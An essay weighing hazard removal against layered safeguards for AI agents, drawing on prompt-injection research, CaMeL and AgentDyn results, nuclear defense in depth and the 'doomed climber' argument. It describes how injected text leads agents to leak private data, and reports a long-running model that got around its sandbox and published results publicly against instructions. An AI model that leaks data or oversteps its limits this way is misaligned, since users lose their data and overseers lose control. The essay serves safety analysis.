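For an agent, moderating a hazard usually means making its actions reversible. The booking company could replace the delete command with one that hides a record for thirty days, after which a separate program that the agent can't access would erase it. The agent could still hide every booking by mistake and briefly disrupt the business, but the bookings could be restored if somebody noticed within the thirty days.

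Designers can also vary the rules by how reversible an action is. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest three tiers for company agents. The agent may read ordinary data freely. It needs a quick confirmation to change the user's own files if the change depends on text from outside. Irreversible actions, such as sending email or moving money, need the strictest checks and more than one form of approval. The proposal comes from a security company and hasn't been convincingly tested, but it would at least spare people from approving trivial requests.

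Reversibility is no help against theft. Nobody can recall a customer list once an agent has emailed it to a stranger.

### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Simplifying a plant gives people fewer chances to make mistakes, as when engineers made relief valves that fit only one way round. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a design that gives prompt injection fewer chances to work. The security organization OWASP ranks prompt injection the most significant risk for applications that use agents, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026).

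The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because the owner's instructions and a stranger's email arrive as one stream of tokens, and the model may follow instructions from either.

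Training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but doesn't stop it. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, working as a coding agent. The attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be, and advised designers to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

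Willison's own advice is to avoid a particular combination of powers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that a stranger could have written
- a way to send information out

If an agent can read outside content, open private data and send information out, a stranger can write to it and tell it to send them that data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official connector for AI agents all had flaws of this kind. GitHub's connector alone could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of such attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He notes that companies usually fixed these flaws by closing the route out, which removes the hazard. But a user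 who connects several separately safe tools can easily recreate the combination.

The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to recognize an attack, but it covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete the database is dangerous even if it has no way to send data out.

### One design, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system meant to stop the attack while keeping all three powers. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

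1. A first model, the planner, reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. A conventional program runs those steps in order. It passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and can return only something in the form of an email address.
3. The program labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an email that a stranger might have written. Anything derived from the address gets the same label.
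4. Before sending, the program checks the label against a policy. If the address is not one the user already trusts, it asks the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the user's password resets. The planner never receives the email, so the instruction can't add a step to the plan. But the email could still cause the second model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. An earlier design by Willison had this flaw, which the labels are meant to catch.

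CaMeL therefore combines hazard removal with a safeguard. Text from strangers can no longer determine which actions the agent takes, whatever it contains. It can still influence the details of an action, and the labels, policies and approval prompts guard against that. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users can tire of the prompts. The design also doesn't protect against a misleading summary that the user then acts on, or a mistake by the planner. If the booking company's agent mistook the live database for the test copy, CaMeL might carry out the planned deletion.

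With CaMeL, a model completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. These are very good results, but only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require it. For instance, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, which requires fetching a code from the user's email. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model treats it with caution, Tool Filter picks the agent's tools before work begins, and DRIFT makes a plan but allows some changes to it.

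| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its planner had to commit to a plan before it could see the checkout page. Tool Filter failed similarly because it withheld tools that seemed unnecessary at the start. Meta SecAlign, a different model trained to ignore instructions in outside text, struck the best balance, completing 55 percent of the tasks and letting 9 percent of the attacks through. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defense, which counts against the case for removal. They also concede that their attacks were weak against the newest models. A more persistent attacker would probably succeed more than 9 percent of the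 time against a defense that depends on the model's judgment.

Later work has raised performance above zero. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where surprises are constant. Their planner writes out in advance what to do in each situation it can foresee, and a typical plan has about 40 branches. These agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could influence which branch the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice for the agent to click.

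### The safety tax

A safety tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up for safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an extreme example. If everyone built only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, AI could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to give up so much. A higher safety tax gives developers a stronger incentive to go ahead without the safety measures.

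Filtering training data seems to have little downside, since it takes under 1 percent of the computation and caused no measured loss in other subjects. However, the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8 percent of the documents, and standard tests may have missed some of the effects. How much an agent loses from being restricted depends on the work. The loss can be small when someone can lay out the steps beforehand, as with paying a bill or moving a file. On the open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn*, DRIFT prevented the GPT-4o agents from completing a little under half of the tasks they could otherwise complete, while Tool Filter, Progent and CaMeL prevented them from completing most or all.

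That difference affects when critics can fairly complain of substitution. A company whose agent does the same five things every day could probably remove most of its dangerous powers, so if it adds a monitor instead, the complaint is fair. A company that sells a general assistant often has no comparable option, because the assistant is meant to solve arbitrary tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, approvingly quotes a group of researchers who say their secure designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

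Some products are useful because of the same ability that makes them hazardous, so removing the hazard would mean withdrawing the product. A security-testing agent has to be able to break into computers, just as gasoline has to be able to burn. An email assistant that answers messages by itself needs access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages, which are all three items on Willison's list.

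Partial removals are still possible. The email assistant can write drafts and leave the sending to its owner, which closes that route out but adds a click per message. For dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a company could filter it out of the model, keep it in a separate database and let the model consult the database only for trusted users. Those users would get the ability they pay for without the knowledge being in the model that everyone else uses.

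## The case for layered safeguards

Developers can filter a model's training data, cut an agent's permissions and keep untrusted text from influencing its plans. Each measure removes some hazards, but nobody has shown that all three together make a general-purpose model safe. Defenders of layered safeguards argue that if developers had to wait for a complete fix, either nobody would deploy anything, or somebody would declare one technique good enough and rely on it alone.

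Engineers have long distrusted that second option. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, written for the NRC, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) use a ship to explain why. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort goes into perfecting that engine. Using different types of engine makes total failure less likely still. Four decent safeguards on an AI model should likewise beat one excellent safeguard, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. But a ship needs engines, so the example doesn't help in deciding whether to keep a hazard.

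Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but that nobody has yet managed it and that it might interfere with too many legitimate uses. They think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favor measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods over approaches that have stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Their remark about removal concerns models that have already learned the capability. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that difficulty by filtering the data before training, but their method works better on facts than on habits.

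Besides seeking a complete fix or layering safeguards, a company can also limit deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says that when a model's risks might outweigh its benefits, the company might release it only to trusted users, run it in a constrained environment, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, to protect against honest mistakes. The case for layered safeguards is therefore most convincing for the hazards that remain after a developer has tried options like these.

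### Five levels in a nuclear plant

OpenAI says it borrowed the layered approach from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. Nuclear regulators adopted it early, largely because they did not know enough about how reactors would behave or how bad an accident might be. In 1957, when large commercial reactors were new, a US government study described the principle for licensing them as "multiple lines of defense". If the reactor core was destroyed, radioactive material would still have to get through the reactor vessel and then the outer container to reach the public. The NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* finds the same lack of knowledge behind decades of later statements of the principle.

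The early scheme had three levels. Engineers designed the plant with generous margins, added controls to correct abnormal operation, and installed safety systems for a set of accidents they had imagined. In 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. That accident and the research around it pushed engineers to plan for accidents worse than the ones they had designed for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the resulting five-level scheme in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

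| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Built-in safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra measures, accident management |
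| 5 | Limit harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant |

The IAEA still uses this scheme. Its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) evaluates plants by the same five levels, and its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) applies the principle to small modular reactors.

The 1996 rules for defense in depth give priority to prevention, because a plant that has left its normal state generally performs worse, which makes later measures less predictable. The number and strength of the layers should depend partly on how much radioactive material the plant holds, so the size of the hazard matters here, as it did to Kletz. Under the rules, having several layers does not justify running the plant while one of them is missing. Such a rule would have barred Bhopal's managers from keeping MIC in Tank 610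 with the refrigeration off.

Still, the first level is mostly about building and running a reactor well, and the core stays radioactive. According to the NRC's historian, experts disagreed after the Second World War about how much weight to give inherently safe features compared with barriers and active systems. Engineers could make some features inherently safe, but they could not remove the fission products without giving up fission.

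AI developers have a harder time than nuclear engineers showing that their layers are adequate. One criterion in the NRC's history is that the containment should fail in fewer than 1 in 100 accidents that severely damage the core, and engineers can at least try to calculate that rate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence. But the company concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

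### Hazards that nobody has identified

A designer cannot deliberately remove a hazard that nobody knows about. In 2000, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered how far regulators should rely on calculated risks. They wrote in the commission's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* that the calculations left out some uncertainties, mainly because the models were inadequate, so "what if we are wrong?" was still a good question. Their answer was to add layers of protection, with the amount depending partly on the degree of uncertainty.

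A general-purpose AI model needs several layers of safeguards because its developers do not choose its abilities one by one, and their tests can miss some of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

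Critics of safeguards also argue from ignorance, but they conclude that it's better to remove the hazard. Removal has the advantage when people know the hazard but not how it will cause harm, as at Bhopal, where the unknown was how water would reach it. But people need layers when they don't know the hazard itself, as with CFCs. Tighter equipment and a rule against venting old refrigerant would have reduced the damage to the ozone layer before anyone understood it, though it's unclear whether anyone would have paid for those precautions.

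Not every layer helps with an unknown hazard, though. A filter for dangerous biology will not detect an agent deleting a database. A separate backup can restore the database whatever caused the deletion, even if nobody foresaw the cause. Nuclear engineers took a similar approach in "symptom-oriented" emergency procedures, which tell operators how to respond to instrument readings before they know the cause. A strict limit on an agent's spending works the same way, since it applies whether the agent is confused, hijacked or faulty in some new way. The argument from unknown hazards therefore supports general limits and backups much more than it supports another specialized filter.

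A developer who fears that a model might learn dangerous biology can leave that material out of the training data without first proving the danger, but someone has to suspect the danger before training starts.

### Time and information

Even a layer that eventually fails can delay the harm. The IAEA's advisers found that in most severe reactor accidents, a substantial period passes between the first fault and the point when core damage becomes unavoidable, which gives trained staff time to act. An AI agent, however, can delete a database before an engineer has read the alert, so a warning alone gives almost no protection. The booking company would do better with a delay built into the deletion, or a program that stops the agent automatically.

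Defenders also value what they can learn from a system in use. OpenAI once held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. It now expects progress to come as a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next safer, and says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Shah and colleagues similarly assume that there will be no large, sudden jumps in ability as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually, which would let developers find their mistakes by testing as they go.

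*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested this approach during limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model did things that earlier tests had not caught, including getting around the limits of its sandbox. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, gave users a better view of the model's work, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

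The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and that all the ones they missed were low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is encouraging evidence from a model in actual use, but it is hard to say how much the layers helped. OpenAI gives no percentage. It tested the safeguards on the kind of failures it had built them to catch, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in the replays. It also made several changes at once, so outsiders cannot tell which helped most.

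OpenAI learned this through a real failure. The model had been instructed to post its results only on an internal messaging system, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was a faster way to train a small language model, so no great harm followed. If the model had published customer records, closing the submission would not have made them private again. Learning from deployment is reasonable only while the first failure is likely to be tolerable. OpenAI reduced the risk by keeping the number of users small. It also stopped using the model once it knew that the safeguards were inadequate, much as the nuclear rule requires.

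Evidence from a wider range of models is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes developers' own figures on prompt injection for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over that period but remained relatively high. The figures come from tests run shortly after each model's release and do not separate the effect of an added layer from that of better training.

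### What developers say they will do

OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core principles. It trains models to follow safety rules and resist manipulation, then adds monitoring and information security around them. In late 2025 it applied this principle to hacking. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI said developers could not rely on any one category of safeguard, such as restricting a model's knowledge or vetting its users.

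More recently, OpenAI has extended its commitment to the period before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out defenses for three stages. The company confines models to sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when its own staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment once outside customers have access. The extension is sensible because the long-running model got out of its sandbox during internal use.

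Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two lines of defense against a model that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. The company first tries to train the model not to pursue the wrong goals. In case that fails, it treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. To prevent misuse by people, the company tests whether a model has a dangerous capability and adds safeguards if it does. A team then tries to defeat those safeguards. Shah and colleagues want this team to have advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker may put in. They also want the team kept apart from the people who built the defenses, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

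The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents defense in depth as a way to get much stronger protection by combining flawed measures, though it makes no policy recommendations. It compares this approach to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together cut infections substantially. Some useful layers are outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack.

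The report also describes limits to layered safeguards. They mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. People who supervise AI tend to trust it more than they should, which weakens human approval as a layer. Even effective safeguards don't ensure safety, because developers and their customers may not adopt them or may implement them badly.

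### When the capability is the hazard

The properties that make gasoline and security-testing agents useful also make them dangerous. Some defenders of layered safeguards extend this point to general-purpose models and conclude that only safeguards can reduce the danger while keeping the models useful. OpenAI notes the overlap between useful and dangerous capabilities in a post on cyber resilience. A model has to find a flaw before it can help repair it, and an attacker also starts by finding the flaw.

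This claim holds up well for general coding skill. A coding agent that had never learned the delete command would be safer, but few people would want it. The developer can still control who gets access and watch for misuse, but those measures do not remove the ability.

The claim fails for the booking company's database credential, since withholding it leaves the agent's skill intact. OpenAI does not dispute this kind of removal, and it recommends least privilege alongside defense in depth in its advice on defending against AI-enabled attacks. The overlap between capability and hazard concerns a model's knowledge, so it does not justify a company's decision to give an agent a credential it doesn't need.

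Specialized knowledge falls somewhere between the two. A virologist may need a model that understands how viruses spread, but the booking company doesn't, and the filtering results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company would lose little without that knowledge. The capability is therefore a separable hazard for most customers, and becomes inseparable only when one model has to serve everybody.

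### When to concentrate on one measure

Someone who believes in layers may still have good reason to put most of the effort into one of them. The simplest case is a small budget. If the booking company can spare one engineer for one day, she should probably use it to set up a backup that the agent cannot reach, since a partly finished backup is worth very little. Concentrating the effort also makes sense when a single measure would do far more than three cheap filters for the same money.

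Determined attackers strengthen the case for concentrating effort on one strong barrier. If a random fault gets past one layer, the next may well stop it, but an attacker can study each layer and look for a way through all of them. Against a skilled enough attacker, several weak layers may add little more than delay, and one barrier they can't get past is more useful. Extra layers also make a system harder to understand. They can interfere with each other, and each new component gives an attacker something else to exploit. A reviewer may find it easier to check one strong argument for safety than six loosely connected ones, although the strong argument could contain a mistake that nobody has noticed.

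Nuclear engineers might have no feasible way to provide independent levels of defense against a sudden break in the steel vessel around a reactor core. The IAEA's advisers therefore recommend making such a break very unlikely through the choice of materials, regular inspection and extra safety margins in the design.

The hardest problem in AI may be getting a highly capable model to pursue the aims its developers intended. Building a new monitor or filter is much easier. If researchers each choose the easier project, they could produce many small defenses while few of them work on the harder problem.

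## The argument that safeguards license unsafe deployments

Researchers who build small defenses instead of working on the harder problem might at least expect to do no damage. Critics of layered safeguards doubt even that. A safeguard can work as designed and still leave people worse off, because somebody puts a dangerous system to use on the strength of it. This is the licensing claim, and as an argument it has four steps:

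1. The safeguards leave the hazard in place.
2. They make the risk look small enough for someone to approve a deployment, or a larger one, that they would otherwise have refused.
3. Exposure grows, as more people use the system for more tasks and give it more powers.
4. The risk that remains in each use, multiplied by the larger number of uses, comes to more harm than there would have been without the safeguards.

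Safeguards leave the hazard in place by definition, so the dispute is over the argument's other steps. People plausibly use a technology more as it gets safer. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of aircraft. If engineers had never learned to build planes that reliably stay up, he would expect people to stay on the ground, not to keep dying in crashes. He also lists reasons a company might release an AI system that is in fact unsafe, including the belief that the company could contain or correct any bad behavior. A monitor or a sandbox gives a manager grounds for that belief.

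Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving certain safety problems could lead to the approval of unsafe systems. Company leaders and policymakers understand some problems and will probably delay deployment until these are solved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may deploy a system without noticing them. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concludes that such work can do more harm than good, and that researchers should put more effort into making the obscure problems obvious.

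### When added use outweighs added safety

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of causing an accident each time someone uses it, people use it *n* times, and each accident does an amount of harm *h*. The expected harm is *p* × *n* × *h*. Safeguards divide the chance per use by R, and the deployment they license multiplies use by E. The expected harm is now:

(*p* ÷ R) × (*n* × E) × *h* = (E ÷ R) × *p* × *n* × *h*

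Expected harm therefore rises when E is greater than R, falls when E is less than R, and stays the same when they are equal. The table applies this to the booking company's agent, using invented figures.

| Case | Chance of deletion per task | Tasks | Expected deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| R = 100, E = 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| R = 100, E = 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

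The same hundredfold safeguard makes harm ten times greater in one case and ten times smaller in the other.

The resulting harm depends on the true value of R, which the manager may not know. Suppose the company has two layers, each of which alone would cut the risk a hundredfold. If they fail independently, R is 10,000, and harm falls to a tenth of its original level even if use grows a thousandfold. If one weakness defeats both, R is only 100, and the same growth in use multiplies the harm by ten, so a manager who wrongly assumed independence would expect harm to fall when it would rise.

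The formula also holds the severity of each accident fixed, although giving the agent more powers makes accidents worse and a good backup makes them milder. For a disaster that can happen only once, the chance of at least one accident is more informative than the expected number of accidents. With the figures in the table, that chance is about 10 percent without safeguards, 63 percent after the thousandfold increase and 1 percent after the tenfold one.

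In a competitive market, E may depend on R. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a mathematical model, built by Robert Trager and four colleagues, of companies that trade safety against performance. In the model, a safety breakthrough lets each company build a more capable and riskier system than before, and competition pushes them all to do so, which can cancel the whole safety gain. Total risk ends up higher than before only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice. A company that already runs at the limit of achievable performance can't convert safety into more performance, so safety improvements always reduce its risk. Small safety gains may therefore do the most good at the least careful companies. The model covers how risky a system each company builds, not how many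 people use it, and it contains no data on how people or companies respond to added safety.

### Counting the benefits

A deployment can be worthwhile even if it increases expected harm. Suppose each task saves the booking company $10 and a deleted database costs it $50,000. Without safeguards, 100 tasks save $1,000 against an expected loss of $5,000, so the company should not use the agent. With the safeguards, 100,000 tasks save $1 million against an expected loss of $50,000. Expected harm is ten times higher, but the company is about $950,000 better off.

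Benefits matter most in the purest case of licensing, where nobody would have used the system without safeguards. Without safeguards, the system would have caused no harm, so any accident counts as an increase. Applied strictly, the fourth step of the argument would condemn aviation, because there would be no plane crashes without aircraft. A critic therefore has to show that the added harm outweighs the added benefit.

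That is easier when the harm falls on someone else. The booking company keeps its savings, but customers who arrive to find no reservation get none. Carlsmith makes the same point about AI in general and compares it to carbon emissions, where the emitter bears little of the harm. Each company may reasonably accept a small risk, but these risks add up across many companies. It is also easier when the possible harm is so great that no saving could make up for it, the case that interests philosophers.

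### If the deployment would have happened anyway

If the manager would have handed over the credential anyway, E would be 1 and any safeguard that works at all would reduce harm. Usually nobody can be sure what the manager would have done. Let *q* be the chance that the company would have deployed the agent on the same scale without safeguards. Expected use without safeguards is then *q* times the use with them, so E is 1/*q*. Safeguards raise expected harm only if *q* is less than 1/R.

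If a safeguard cuts risk a hundredfold, the critic has to believe that the company had less than a 1 percent chance of deploying without it. If the safeguard only halves the risk, the critic has to believe only that the chance was below 50 percent. The argument is therefore hard to make against strong safeguards and fairly easy to make against weak ones that people find reassuring.

Some readers of Dai's essay objected on this ground. One doubted what he called the "halt assumption", that leaders will stop when they can see an unsolved problem. He pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". This is one anecdote, and it concerns a customer's decision to buy rather than a developer's decision to release. Developers' release rules are better evidence, though still indirect.

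Carlsmith gives a reason to expect more such cases. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and can design vaccines, win elections and make their users rich, but would seize power if they could. He thinks some people would use them anyway, and that rivals would feel pressure to follow. Safeguards would probably not determine whether anyone used a system that valuable, though they might determine how soon. At the other extreme, nobody intentionally deploys a system that plainly doesn't work. Safeguards are most likely to license unsafe deployments between these extremes, such as that of an agent that saves some engineers' time but could also destroy the company's database.

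Allowing only hazard removal, and not safeguards, is also dangerous. Such a rule might stop some companies from deploying, but others could balk at the safety tax and deploy with neither.

### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the most ambitious version of the argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They present it as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept.

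You are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip. If you refuse, she will fall soon and perhaps break some bones. If you hand it over, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall may kill her. You should keep the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues think AI safety measures may be like the chalk, and they set out four premises:

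- **Certain failure:** A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse:** The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** You expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety measures than if you don't.
- **Common decency:** If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

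The argument concludes that you should not make AI safer. Its premises are about expected outcomes, so good or bad luck in particular cases doesn't refute it. In the cliff analogy, there may be spikes or pillows at the bottom, as long as higher falls are worse on average. Unlike the licensing argument, it doesn't require anyone to approve a deployment because of the safety measure. If AI grows more powerful every year regardless, anything that delays the first failure means that a more powerful system will be the one that fails.

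Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time. They concede that maintenance checklists may have led to larger aircraft and so to deadlier crashes, but say the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh this harm.

They consider three replies to the argument. Optimists deny that failure is certain. Having fewer disasters isn't enough for this reply, because a longer wait means a worse disaster at the end of it. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and the paper gives three reasons to doubt that it can:

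- **Bottlenecking:** Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical switch, and this puts a ceiling on its reliability.
- **Perfection barrier:** Each further step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, as hitting a bullseye is harder than hitting the board. Causing damage requires no such precision.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** Even if AI's power to protect keeps pace with its power to harm, the balance will wobble, and one bad moment is enough. The later it comes, the more damage it does.

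Mitigators accept that a failure will come but want to reduce the harm, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same three problems apply, and that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it. Mitigation may also change when failures happen, which can raise the expected damage even if the average date stays the same. If damage equals the square of the year in which the failure happens, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. They allow that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, could both prevent a fall and soften it, and that these might be a great idea.

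Holists consider what happens after the first failure. Some think people will learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The paper replies that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse for the same reason. Others expect AI's benefits to outweigh even a catastrophe. The paper dismisses this as too speculative, since a system able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. That may be right, but the conclusion then depends on a judgment about benefits, as it did for aircraft.

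A third group of holists thinks people should prevent smaller disasters even if a final one is unavoidable. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but obviously you should still do it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure the final AI disaster is coming, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. They also argue that seemingly safe AI will attract more funding, which could bring the final disaster sooner. This last point is close to the licensing argument.

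### The weakest premise

Replies to the paper seem to have been mostly informal. Commenters on the forum LessWrong asked whether it assumes its conclusion, and objected that it overlooks pausing AI development, which they regard as the central safety proposal. The first complaint is unfair, since the premises are explicit and none of them alone amounts to the claim that safety is bad. The second is partly right. A pause takes the climber off the wall, so the comparison premise doesn't hold for it, but the paper does mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of its argument.

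The premise that failure is certain is a strong one, and its importance depends on the period considered. Any fixed yearly chance of failure makes failure practically certain eventually. But if bottlenecks keep that chance at 1 in 10,000, the total chance of failure over a century is only about 1 percent. If the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2 percent. The bottleneck argument gives reason to doubt that the chance could keep halving, but it does not establish where the decline would stop.

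The premise that things get worse is weaker still, because it judges the world by its first failure. Suppose AI could do one unit of damage in its first year, two in its second, and so on for ten years. Without safety measures it fails every year, for a total of 55 units. With them it fails only in years 5 and 10, for a total of 15. The first failure is five times as bad and the total is less than a third as large. Saying that the argument applies afresh to each climb doesn't help, because AI developers don't return to the ground after a fall. (The paper presents holism as an attack on the comparison premise, but holists grant that safety makes the first failure worse. What they deny is that this makes the world worse.)

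If the last failure kills everyone, the totals matter less than whether an early failure would prevent it. A climber who falls from four feet stops climbing, but the sandbox failure of OpenAI's long-running model only interrupted the model's use. Carlsmith similarly expects some responses to early warnings to be "band-aids" that correct a system's visible behavior without changing its objectives.

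Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, supply a version of the missing step. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI, each a slice in a Swiss cheese model:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

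The three philosophers recommend that people who are counting on a ban use accidents to win support for it. Preventing small accidents could then do harm by keeping the public complacent.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this argument compelling but reject the strategy. They doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm now for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also think it would be hard to get an accident that leads to a ban in time. Companies could explain away a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. An AI system that hides its aims until it is powerful might give no warning. They propose instead using the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to build a movement for a ban, an approach they admit is also ethically dubious.

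Another critic argues that powerful AI might share human values, an objection that bears more directly on the claim that failure is certain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Even if they are right, it still doesn't follow that a worse first failure makes for a worse world.

### Removing part of the hazard

Cappelen and colleagues make no exception for hazard removal in the doomed climber argument, so anyone who wants developers to remove hazards should be careful about citing it. They list containment, which leaves the hazard in place, alongside value learning, which tries to change what makes an AI system dangerous by training it to adopt human values. Both count as chalk if they let AI become more powerful before it first fails. Removal would escape the argument only if it were so complete that no failure ever followed,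 because the first premise would then be false.

Others have raised similar worries about work on the hazard itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that safety research can make AI risks arrive sooner, and they want researchers to report its effects on general capabilities as well as on safety. The philosopher Yum argues that reducing the risk of misaligned AI conflicts with reducing the risk of misuse, presumably because a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants. Kirk-Giannini, whose proposal Yum criticizes, shares many of these concerns but replies that he claimed only that it would reduce the risk of people losing control of AI.

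Partial removal can also license a deployment. If the booking company takes the database credential away from its agent, the manager may feel safe enough to let the agent answer customers' email, which exposes it to prompt injection from anyone who writes in. The expected harm from leaked customer data could then rise by more than the expected harm from deletions fell.

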